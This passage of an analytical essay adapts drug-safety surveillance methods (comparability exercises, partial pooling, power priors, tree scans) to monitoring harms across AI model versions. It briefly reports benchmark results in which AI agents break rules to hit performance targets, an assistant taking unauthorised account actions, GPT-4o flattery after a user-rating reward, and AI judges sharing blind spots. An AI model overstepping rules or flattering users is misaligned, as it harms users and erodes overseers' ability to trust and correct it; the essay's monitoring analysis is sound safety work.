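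Stoppers with a protective coating did not release the compounds, and neither did uncoated stoppers when the drug contained albumin. The old stopper and the new stabiliser caused the problem only in combination. Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, checked this explanation against the cases in patients who had injected the drug under the skin:

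| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with uncoated stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |
| Polysorbate 80, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 0.14 |
| Albumin, all forms | 10 | 598,690 | 0.17 |

The rate with uncoated stoppers was 15 times the rate with coated ones. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide (2.7 to 594) because the rate with coated stoppers is based on a single case. Johnson & Johnson funded the study.

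*Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* notes that some researchers suspect the drug became less stable in heat without albumin. The figures for vials and coated syringes count against this, because those products also contained polysorbate 80. At the rate for uncoated stoppers, they would have produced about 40 cases in total, but they produced two. Differences in storage could still explain part of the gap.

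| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Polysorbate 80 replaces albumin, and cases begin to rise |
| 2001 | Coated stoppers introduced for some doses |
| December 2002 | European authorities advise against injecting Eprex under the skin in kidney patients |
| April 2003 | Coated stoppers replace the remaining uncoated ones |
| 2004 | Researchers publish the stopper investigation |

The European restriction came more than four years after the change, and removing the cause took about five. Part of the delay was biological, since patients had taken Eprex for an average of nine months before diagnosis. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, 2004) reported that incidence fell by 83% after new procedures for storing, handling and administering the drug. But at about the time the company was replacing the stoppers, doctors were also switching patients to intravenous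 doses, which had caused no cases in 871,098 patient-years. The fall in cases therefore cannot show which measure worked.

It was also hard to show that the repaired product was safe. *Incidence of erythropoietin antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia* describes a later registry of patients who used the new syringe or competing drugs. The rate was 35.8 per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex and 14.0 for the competitors, a ratio of 2.56 with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 15.31. An interval this wide implies about three cases for Eprex and two for the competitors. The Eprex rate equals 3.6 per 10,000 patient-years, about the same as the rate for the faulty syringes. With only about three cases, that similarity could easily be chance, and a registry probably catches cases that spontaneous reports miss.

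A clinical study of ordinary size would probably have missed the problem. At 3.43 cases per 10,000 patient-years, a trial that followed 1,000 people for a year would have had a 71% chance of seeing no case. Ruling out that rate would take about 8,700 patient-years without a case. A laboratory test could have found the rubber compounds immediately if somebody had thought to look for them. The company's investigators had known for some time that patients were falling ill, but their checks found nothing until they ran the right test.

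### How often changes turn out to be harmless

Eprex is an exception. *Authorized manufacturing changes for therapeutic monoclonal antibodies (mAbs)* (2016) counted 404 manufacturing changes approved up to October 2014 in the EMA's public files on 29 antibodies. It classed 22 as high risk, 286 as moderate and 96 as low. The median antibody had 11 changes, and infliximab, a treatment for arthritis and bowel disease, had 50. The drug company Egis paid for the study and its employees wrote it. The study counted approvals rather than outcomes in patients.

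According to *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, many changes to Remicade (a brand of infliximab) and Humira, including moves to new factories, left product quality unaltered. The sugars and laboratory activity of MabThera and Enbrel batches did change, but without clinical consequences. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment* describes unwanted drift as rare, with only two reports among cancer antibodies.

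One exception is Herceptin, a breast cancer antibody. Some batches became less able to trigger the immune cells that attack tumours. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* points out that routine surveillance did not detect this change. Companies developing copies of Herceptin found it when they compared batches in the laboratory, and the effect on patients is still unclear.

This record is good evidence that most changes caused no large, common harm. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because doctors could easily miss a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 among people who are already seriously ill.

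Antibodies are also an unusually favourable case because they share a common structure, and regulators have decades of experience of how differences in it affect patients. Niazi (2026), in *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development*, argues that laboratory similarity can predict clinical performance "in many, though not all, contexts". He considers proteins such as Eprex less predictable because small differences in their sugars can change how they behave in the body. Confidence in a comparability exercise should therefore depend on both how similar the test results are and how well people understand the product.

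### The same exercise for a model update

A provider could run a comparability exercise when it updates a model. Instead of quality attributes, it would compare types of behaviour, such as how the model responds to suicidal users, whether it refuses to help with an attack, or how often it invents medical facts. The provider would fix a set of test requests for each behaviour, decide how large a difference it will accept, and run the requests on the old and new configurations, including their system prompts, filters and routers. The Eprex case is a reason to test the whole configuration, since two parts that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

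Most comparisons look only at the average failure rate. A more informative measure is the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. Let g(x) be 1 if the answer to request x is harmful and 0 if it is acceptable. Then

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

D has two components. Let b be the share of requests where the old answer was acceptable and the new one is harmful, and c the share where the harmful answer has become acceptable. Then

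D = b + c
change in the average failure rate = b − c

If b and c are equal, the average does not change, however large D is.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 test requests, 100 of which involve self-harm:

| | Requests | Old version fails | New version fails | Newly harmful | Newly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 100 | 2 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Everything else | 900 | 48 | 30 | 11 | 29 |
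| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Both versions fail 5% of the time overall, but D is 6%, and failures on self-harm requests have risen tenfold. If the two versions were equally safe on self-harm, each changed outcome would be as likely to be a fixed failure as a new one, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would occur about 4 times in 100,000. Pooling self-harm reports from the two versions because their average failure rates match would be a serious mistake.

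Software researchers call a request that worked before an update and fails after it a "negative flip". In the small trial by Chishti and colleagues, Claude models performed consistently across versions on database and login code but varied more on tasks requiring structured output. A single average could have hidden this difference.

Averages also treat all failures as equally serious. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, compare an assistant that rewrites a meeting note badly with one that carries out an unauthorised action on a customer's account. They propose a separate limit for each severe type of failure, so that improvements elsewhere cannot offset an increase in severe failures. A comparability exercise needs the same rule, because otherwise better recipe advice could offset worse answers to suicidal users.

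A language model can give different answers to the same request. If a version fails a request 10% of the time at random, two runs of that version will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The provider therefore has to measure how often two runs of the old version disagree and compare D with that figure, or run each request many times and compare failure rates.

### Setting the margin

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that they are the same. With only 20 test requests, almost any two models would pass a test for significant differences. An equivalence test instead requires the provider to choose a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, and to show that the true difference is smaller.

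If the two versions are in fact equally safe on average, the number of requests needed for an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no worse than the margin is about

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / margin² ≈ 6.2 × D / margin²

If D is 6% and the margin is two percentage points, this gives 930 requests, so the 1,000 in the example are enough. The new version would probably pass on its average score despite its tenfold increase in self-harm failures. A separate two-point margin for self-harm would have caught that increase. However, if D is 4%, showing that a good update meets that margin takes about 620 self-harm requests, and the example has 100.

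The number of test conversations needed rises quickly as harms become rarer. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the provider wants to show that the new one has not doubled that rate. The margin is then 1 in 10,000. If the versions fail in different conversations, D is about 2 in 10,000, and the provider needs about 124,000 test conversations with each version. Software could run that many, but a person or program would also have to judge the answers accurately enough to find the few bad ones.

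Small changes in D can also matter a great deal for a popular service. If D is 1% and the service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100,000 a day would turn out differently. If one in a hundred of those went from acceptable to dangerous, there would be 1,000 more dangerous answers a day, twice as many as before.

The margin also depends on what the test is for. A provider that wants to release an update only needs to show that it is no worse than the old version. An analyst who wants to add the new version's cases to the old count needs to know that it is also no better, because cases from a safer version would dilute the signal from a dangerous one. Q5E similarly notes in a footnote that a change that significantly improves a medicine may be acceptable, but the two products may no longer be comparable.

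The margins people use now are mostly guesses. Chishti and colleagues suggest a pass rate above 95% for complex database code and no security violations, but they acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. Meeting a limit of zero violations also doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a provider runs 25 security requests five times each and sees no violation, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.4% by the rule of three, or higher if the repeated runs resemble each other.

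The comparison also requires access to the old version. The Eprex investigators could run their new chromatography test on the albumin formulation because it was still on sale in Canada. If the test that matters is devised only later, as it was with Eprex, a retired model's saved answers will not help.

### What companies compare today

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine AI providers they studied already publish safety comparisons between successive versions of their models. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports how refusal rates and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro. Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 on cyberattacks, weapons and child safety. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long and includes comparisons with earlier Opus models.

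Comparisons by category are much better than a single average. But the change in a refusal rate is b − c, from which readers cannot work out D. A model that refuses the same share of requests as its predecessor may be refusing different ones. Providers could fix this fairly easily by publishing, for each category, how many test requests went from pass to fail and how many went from fail to pass, without revealing the requests.

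The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives such comparisons a legal use. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

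Signatories normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, but a model that qualifies is exempt, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". In the speaker's example, if Anthropic has shown that Opus, its largest model, is safe, it could rely on that when it releases Sonnet and Haiku with similar safeguards.

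This is a reasonable shortcut for the risks the code is meant to address, such as help with biological weapons, because a model that knows less about pathogens than one already judged safe is unlikely to be more dangerous in that respect. The same reasoning doesn't apply to harms such as encouraging a delusion, where a less capable model can easily be worse. Passing the test also shows only that the new model is no worse, which does not justify adding the two models' harm reports together.

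### From test scores to harm

Q5E allows a maker to rely on laboratory tests alone when it understands how the measured attributes relate to safety in patients. If nobody has established that relationship and the products differ, the maker may need to run studies in people. For AI models, the relationship between test scores and harm is mostly unknown. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development, and no published study appears to have measured how well a model's safety scores predict how many people come to harm.

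The closest work is by Williams and colleagues, who checked their pre-release forecasts against real use. But they counted bad answers, and nobody knows how many bad answers about medication, for example, lead to one hospital admission.

Measuring this would require a safety score and a harm rate for each of several versions, and rapid turnover makes the harm rates very imprecise. Suppose ten versions have true relative risks spread evenly from 1 to 1.5, and a safety test measures those risks perfectly. In the earlier example, a version with 100 million users was expected to generate about 12 reports in six weeks at a 1% reporting rate. With so few reports per version, chance alone would reduce the correlation between test scores and reported harm to about 0.4. A correlation across ten versions must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the comparison would probably fail to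 show that even a perfect test predicts harm.

With complete hospital records, each version would have about 1,150 expected events, and the same test would show a correlation of about 0.97. Differences between the versions' users would lower the correlation unless the provider assigned users to versions at random. The provider would also have to match its records with the hospitals' for a series of versions before it could trust the next version's test scores.

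## Pooling evidence across versions

A comparability exercise ends with a decision to continue the old count or start a new one. For most AI updates, nobody can yet justify either choice with confidence. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two.

If the five versions described earlier each have 10 expected events and a relative risk of 1.5, each produces about 15 cases. That is just under the alarm threshold of 15.2, so an analyst who counts each version separately finds no signal. Together they produce about 75 cases against 50 expected, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

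Now suppose that one version has a relative risk of 3 and the other four are harmless. If each version is counted separately, the harmful one stands out immediately, with 30 cases against 10. Pooling all five gives 70 cases against 50, a relative risk of 1.4. This still triggers the alarm, but the estimate is wrong for every version. It understates the serious harm from one and implies that the other four are harmful.

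So adding works in the first case and separate counting in the second, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which case applies.

### Weighing a version against its family

Partial pooling begins with an assumption about how much versions differ. Let θ_v be the logarithm of version v's relative risk, so that a harmless version has θ_v = 0. The analyst assumes that these values come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ²:

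θ_v ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the family's average and τ is the spread around it. If τ = 0.2, about 95% of versions have a risk within a factor of 1.5 of the average.

Each version also has its own raw estimate, y_v, the logarithm of observed cases divided by expected cases. Its sampling variance s² is roughly 1 divided by the number of observed cases. The partially pooled estimate is

μ + w × (y_v − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

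The weight w is close to 1 when the version has plenty of data and close to 0 when it has little or when the family varies little. For the bad version, with 30 cases, μ = 0 and τ = 0.2:

w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 1/30) ≈ 0.55
0.55 × ln 3 ≈ 0.60
e^0.60 ≈ 1.8

Partial pooling has lowered the estimate from 3.0 to 1.8. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so the analyst would still see a harm, but would estimate 8 extra cases instead of 20. The estimate fell this far because the analyst, by setting τ = 0.2, in effect ruled out a threefold risk before looking at the data.

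Fixing μ at 0 also distorts the estimates in the other case. If all five versions have 15 cases, the formula lowers each estimate from 1.5 to about 1.2, because fixing μ at 0 assumes the versions are harmless on average, which they are not. Estimating μ from the five versions together is better, and the next table shows the results for several values of τ.

| τ | One bad version: its estimate (true value 3) | One bad version: estimate for each harmless one | All at 1.5: 95% interval for each version |
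|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.13–1.98 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.05–2.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.95–2.38 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.92–2.46 |

With a larger τ, the analysis detects the harmful version again and no longer flags the harmless ones. But the lower ends of the intervals in the last column also fall below 1, so the analysis again misses the harm that the versions share.

The analyst can estimate τ from the spread of the five results. Five equal counts give τ = 0, which means full pooling. Counts of 30, 10, 10, 10 and 10 give a τ of about 0.57 and an estimate of 2.8 for the bad version, close to the true value. With a fifth as many events (6 cases in the bad version and 2 in each of the others, against 2 expected), the same method gives a τ of only 0.12, and the estimates are 1.7 for the bad version and 1.6 for each harmless one. Partial pooling is most likely to hide a bad version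 when the counts are small, which is also when analysts have most reason to use it.

### One class warning and one bad hip

In 2003 a British committee warned against giving the antidepressant paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, as *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* recounts. Individual trials of other antidepressants provided little evidence about suicide risk. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* explains that a single trial rarely includes enough suicidal acts to test whether a drug affects the risk, partly because trials usually exclude acutely suicidal people.

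The FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants with 4,400 young patients. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. If the groups were of equal size, the average trial had about 4 cases on the drug and 2 on placebo, too few to show that the drug raised the risk, while all the trials together had about 88 and 44. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on every antidepressant.

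The warning also covered fluoxetine, which *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes as the only antidepressant with evidence of some benefit in depressed young people. FDA's advisers were not unanimous about the warning. Prescriptions for young patients fell afterwards and suicides rose, though people still dispute whether the warning did more harm than good. Pooling can be accurate about a class on average and still disadvantage its best member.

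Pooling results across models of metal-on-metal hip would have hidden the worst one. In hip resurfacing, surgeons cap the top of the thigh bone with metal instead of removing it. Australia's joint registry records the exact model each patient receives and whether they later need another operation on the hip, called a revision. Prosser, Yates and colleagues (2010), in *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, analysed 12,093 resurfacing operations. After adjustment for age and sex, resurfacing hips as a class had a revision rate 1.4 times that of conventional hip replacements. One model, the ASR, had 2.2 times the rate of the other resurfacing hips. Prosser and colleagues found no differences in patients or surgeons that explained the ASR's higher rate.

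Surgeons had revised 3.6% of all the resurfaced hips. Without the ASR the figure would have been 3.4%. The difference was small because the ASR made up only 9% of the operations, so an analyst watching the class total would have noticed almost nothing.

*Poor outcome of revised resurfacing hip arthroplasty* gives the counts for each model, so we can try partial pooling on real data. The next table uses the Birmingham, by far the most common model, as the centre of the family (μ = 0) and sets τ to 0.5.

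| Model | Revisions | Years of follow-up | Expected at the Birmingham's rate | Raw relative rate | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 64 | 2,814 | 22 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Bionik | 5 | 181 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Adept | 4 | 525 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bionik has the highest raw revision rate, but that rate is based on five revisions. After pooling, the ASR ranks first, and regulators should worry about it before the Bionik. Partial pooling works well here because the ASR had 64 revisions of its own.

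The ASR hip implant went on sale in 2003, and the registry first reported its high revision rate in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. Other hip resurfacing implants did better. *Seventeen-year outcomes for a contemporary total hip resurfacing prosthesis in Australia* found that 94% of implants of another model were still in place after 17 years.

### Discounting old versions

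Instead of treating all versions alike, an analyst can single out the newest one and ask how much the older data should count. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

For harm counts, the analyst multiplies the old cases and the old expected events by a₀ and adds them to the new ones. Suppose the four harmless versions came first, with 40 cases against 40 expected, and the bad version is the newest, with 30 cases against 10 expected. With a₀ = 1, the relative risk is 70/50 = 1.4. With a₀ = 0.25, it is (30 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 2, and with a₀ = 0, it is 3.

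Analysts have mostly had to pick a₀ by judgement. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the value that predicts new data best:

a₀ = d / (2 N₀ D + d)

Here d is the number of unknown parameters (one, for a single relative risk), N₀ is the number of old observations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the old and new data differ per observation. The old data count as a₀N₀ observations. However large N₀ gets, a₀N₀ never exceeds d/(2D), so any real difference between versions limits how much the old data can contribute.

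For harm counts, D = r − 1 − ln r, where r is the new version's relative risk, the old version's relative risk is 1, and the amount of data is measured in expected events.

| New version's relative risk | Most the old record can be worth, in expected events |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 107 |
| 1.2 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

The formula is meant for large samples, so the smallest figures are rough, but the most that an earlier version's data can contribute is still small. In the earlier example, a version with 100 million users and complete hospital records had 1,150 expected events. If its successor is 20% riskier, those 1,150 events count as no more than 28 when estimating the successor's risk.

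The analyst does not know r, but Reznik shows that a discount that is wrong by a factor of two reduces accuracy only slightly. The alternative is to estimate a₀ from the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that this method can discard the old data entirely but can never pool them fully, even when the two versions are identical. This fault is tolerable for surveillance because it errs towards treating a new version as different from the old one.

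*From priors to performance* (2026) describes another variant, the robust prior, which mixes the distribution learned from old data with a vague one. The data shift the weight between the two, so a version that doesn't fit the family is pulled toward it less. Suppose an analyst gives 80% of the weight to the family distribution (μ = 0, τ = 0.2) and 20% to a vague one with a spread of 1. For the version with 30 cases, almost all the weight moves to the vague distribution, and the estimate is 2.9 instead of 1.8. For a version with 10 cases, 92% of the weight stays on the family distribution. This method seems the best suited of those here to AI versions, because most updates change little and a few change a lot.

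Risk may also drift, so that each version is more like the one just before it than like older ones. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews methods that give every earlier dataset its own discount, which would let the analyst give older versions less weight. A simpler approach treats θ as a random walk, in which each version's value is the last one plus a random step. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each version has 10 expected events, the newest version's own data get about 46% of the weight, the previous version's 25% and the one before that 13%. All the earlier versions together are worth no more than about 12 expected events, however many there are.

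### Grouping harms as well as versions

Analysts can also borrow evidence from related harms. Trials record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, most of them rare. In 2004 Berry and Berry proposed a three-level model that groups events into body systems and body systems into a whole. According to *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, the model allows for similarity between events in the same body system and borrows evidence both within and across systems. If a drug slightly increases nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, each finding strengthens the others. But if one event shows a large difference and the others show small ones, the model shrinks its estimate of the large difference towards zero, as happened with the bad version.

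*Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, a later review, covers 18 methods that use such groupings. For a chatbot, the groups might be harms to mental health, bad medical advice and insecure code, each containing specific failures. Grouping assumes that failures in the same group have something in common, which isn't guaranteed for language models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared generations of GPT models on psychological safety, found that a model can remain highly empathetic while failing to recognise a crisis. An analyst who combined empathy and crisis recognition under "mental health" could miss that failure.

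### Searching the family tree

A tree-based scan statistic locates an excess within a family without fixing μ or τ in advance. Martin Kulldorff proposed it in 2003 for deaths from occupational disease, and researchers first used it for drug safety about ten years later, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The analyst arranges the data as a tree, cuts it at every possible branch, and tests whether the group below each cut has more cases than expected.

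Suppose versions 1 to 3 come from one base model, versions 4 and 5 come from a newer one, and each version again has 10 expected events. The analyst calculates the log-likelihood ratio, the same measure used in weekly testing, for each version, each branch and the whole tree.

| Cases in versions 1 to 5 | Highest value for a single version | Highest value for a branch | Value for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
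| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 30 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The largest value in each row is at the level where the problem lies. In the third row, that is the newer branch, so an investigator would start with whatever versions 4 and 5 share. Searching many overlapping groups produces false alarms, so the analyst simulates many datasets with no safety problem, records the highest value anywhere in each tree, and checks whether the highest value in the real data exceeds nearly all of them. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* notes that this adjustment covers every cut at once.

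Most studies that use tree-based scan statistics build the tree from diagnoses and scan it for the effects of one drug. AI surveillance needs something closer to the reverse, a scan of many exposures for links to one outcome. *Using tree-based scan statistics to assess vaccines* (2026) scanned a tree of 99 vaccine codes for links to Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Among 2,584 cases, it found signals for influenza vaccines, one COVID-19 vaccine and several others. Earlier work had found signals for all of these groups, and the scan missed no vaccine with a known link.

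The nearest precedent for tracing harms through a model's ancestry comes from vaccine manufacturing. An abstract in the Sentinel Initiative's *Use of TreeScan by Non-Sentinel Investigators* describes how Mahaux and colleagues (2019) built a tree of vaccine batches, from seed batches through intermediate batches to the final product. They linked the tree to harm reports by batch number to find the manufacturing step that caused an excess of reports, but tested the method only on simulated data. An AI provider could build a similar tree from base models, rounds of fine-tuning and system prompts. Outsiders mostly could not, because providers publish little about which version descends from which.

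Scans still need cases. Li, Gao and colleagues cite simulations in which small samples produced inaccurate alerts and too many false alarms.

### How alike AI versions are

These methods all rely on the analyst having reason to expect that versions resemble one another. The obvious reason is that versions from one company often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. Researchers have measured both whether different models make the same mistakes and whether successive versions fail equally often.

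Most of the evidence shows that models have a great deal in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

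Newer studies also find correlated errors across models, with exceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that 38 models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and that the excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though the weaker models in the same test averaged 0.90.

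Being from the same family has surprisingly little effect on whether two models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from one company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and other pairs among 15 small models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had frontier models judge pairs of answers. The average error correlation was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. If models share harms in the same way they share test mistakes, a rival's current model may be as good a guide to a new version's harms as the company's own previous model.

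Two models can fail on the same requests but at very different rates, and pooling harm counts depends on the rates. The best matched comparison is in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which has since added models from 2026. It put nine pairs of older and newer models through the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking a rule. Misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Most of the other changes could be due to chance.

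These results give a rough idea of τ. If two versions come from the same distribution, the difference between their log rates has variance 2τ². The eight pairs other than Claude Opus, whose newer version had no misconduct, imply a τ of about 0.34. Leaving out the GPT pair as well lowers it to 0.17. Both figures include some chance variation, so the true spread is smaller. A τ of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for most updates but far too small for the GPT update, where misconduct more than tripled. This supports using a prior that gives the older version's data less weight when the newer version's data conflict with them.

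Conversations from real users also show some versions performing alike and others differing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had an AI judge rate 15,555 health conversations. The judge rated about one in five as high-risk. Ratings for GPT-4o and GPT-5 were nearly indistinguishable in all four countries, so pooling the two versions would be defensible for this harm. But among the 240 users who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversations took place, and the ratings measure risk, not injuries.

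The overall trend is upward at every step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which fits the drift model. Gemini fits it less well. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. A drift model would have used 2.5 as the best guide to 3.0, but the score for 2.0 was much closer.

Correlated errors cause one further problem, in the measurement. If AI judges score the conversations of every version, and the judges miss the same harms, adding versions does not average the mistake away. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

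n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation of their errors. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had ρ = 0.56, which makes them worth 1.4. Human checks on a sample of conversations would do more for the estimate than a fourth judge.

### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

Hospitals usually monitor each AI tool by its task, but one language model may write discharge instructions, summarise hospital stays and draft notes from recorded visits, all of which rely on the ability to summarise. Kellogg and colleagues propose pooling evidence across tasks by monitoring each shared capability (summarisation, translation, safety guardrails) in every task that uses it.

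In their hypothetical example, staff occasionally flag missing information in all three tasks, but too rarely to reveal a pattern in any one. Grouping the reports shows that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and the hospital fixes all three tools by shortening the input first. With invented numbers for illustration, if each task has 4 expected errors and 7 observed, chance would produce at least that many 11% of the time. For the three tasks together, with 12 expected and 21 observed, the figure is about 1%.

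They would still mostly monitor each model separately, but they argue that a weakness found in one should prompt checks of related models, because many share training data and methods. The evidence on correlated errors supports this, and suggests that "related" should include competitors' models. Using similarity to decide which models to check is also safer than using it to justify adding up their harm counts, because a wrong guess leads to only one unnecessary test.

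Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's limits. Nobody has a complete list of capabilities, many of the measures still need human review, and very risky uses need their own oversight. Grouping by capability can also dilute a problem that affects only one task, such as discharge instructions in a single language, just as pooling versions dilutes a problem in one version.

### When a new training method breaks the assumption

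Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any harm data, the analyst has no reason to expect one version to be riskier than another. A provider that has just changed its training method often has such a reason. When OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o in April 2025, the earlier versions' record on flattery stopped being a fair guide to the new one, although the name stayed the same. Their record on arithmetic errors, for example, may have remained usable.

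For each harm, the analyst should decide separately whether to pool, based on what the change between versions could plausibly affect. A new reward signal affects the behaviors that users or graders like, while a new base model can affect almost anything. Longer memory or the ability to act on a user's accounts creates harms that the old versions have no record of, so pooling their zero counts would make the new version look safe. Pooling can also overstate risk. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which maps the kinds of questions models get wrong, found that newer OpenAI models had eliminated whole categories of failure, and including old cases from those categories would inflate the new version's estimate.

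A new training method doesn't always make much difference. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judge models further with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between the judges' errors fell only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This evidence is limited to judging errors in small models, but it is a reason not to restart every count whenever a provider announces a new technique.

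Case counts after release provide a later check on whether to pool a version. With μ = 0, τ = 0.2 and 10 expected events, the family predicts between about 3 and 17 cases for the next version. If there are 30, far outside that range, the analyst should stop pooling that version. But this check works only after people have been harmed. The provider knows about the training change before release, and until it tells outsiders, they can only guess which updates need a larger τ.

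A version that leaves the family starts with only its own data, so with 10 expected events the smallest relative risk an analyst can detect is again about 1.9. If its successors use the same training method, they form a new family with its own μ and τ once there are three or four of them.

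## Harms that develop over many versions

Pooling and separate counting both assign each case of harm to one version. This is reasonable for a harm that appears within days, because the person is probably still using the version that caused it. But suppose a harm takes six months to appear and the provider moves its users to a new version every 60 days. People harmed by version A will be using version D by the time anyone notices. They will name D in their reports, so D's count will rise, but returning everyone to C will not help.

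Some harms may need long exposure as well as a long latency, which is the time between exposure and harm. If a person loses a skill after a year of relying on AI, about six versions contributed, and perhaps none of them would have caused the loss alone. To study such harms, analysts have to follow people instead of versions.

The main AI harms that might develop over many versions are loss of skill, emotional dependence and worsening mental illness. Evidence about their lasting effects is limited.

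### Weighting past use

The analyst first records which version each user had in each month, and for how many hours. Adding up the hours would treat an hour last week and an hour last year as equally dangerous. Weighted cumulative exposure (WCE) instead gives past use a weight that depends on how long ago it was:

WCE(u) = Σ w(u − t) × X(t)

Here u is the month in which the analyst assesses the user, X(t) is the amount of use in month t, and w(u − t) is the weight given to use u − t months earlier. The sum runs over all months up to u.

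The weights can include a lag, a recent period given zero weight. *Predicted 25-hydroxyvitamin D over the adult lifetime*, a study of vitamin D and ovarian cancer, leaves out the two years before the assessment date. A lag excludes use that came too late to cause the harm. It also excludes use that the harm may have caused, since somebody becoming depressed may talk to a chatbot more in the weeks before a diagnosis.

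Suppose a user has a year of history on three versions and falls ill in month 12. The analyst ignores use in the last three months, counts use from three to five months before the illness in full, counts use from six to eight months before it at half weight, and counts anything older at a quarter weight.

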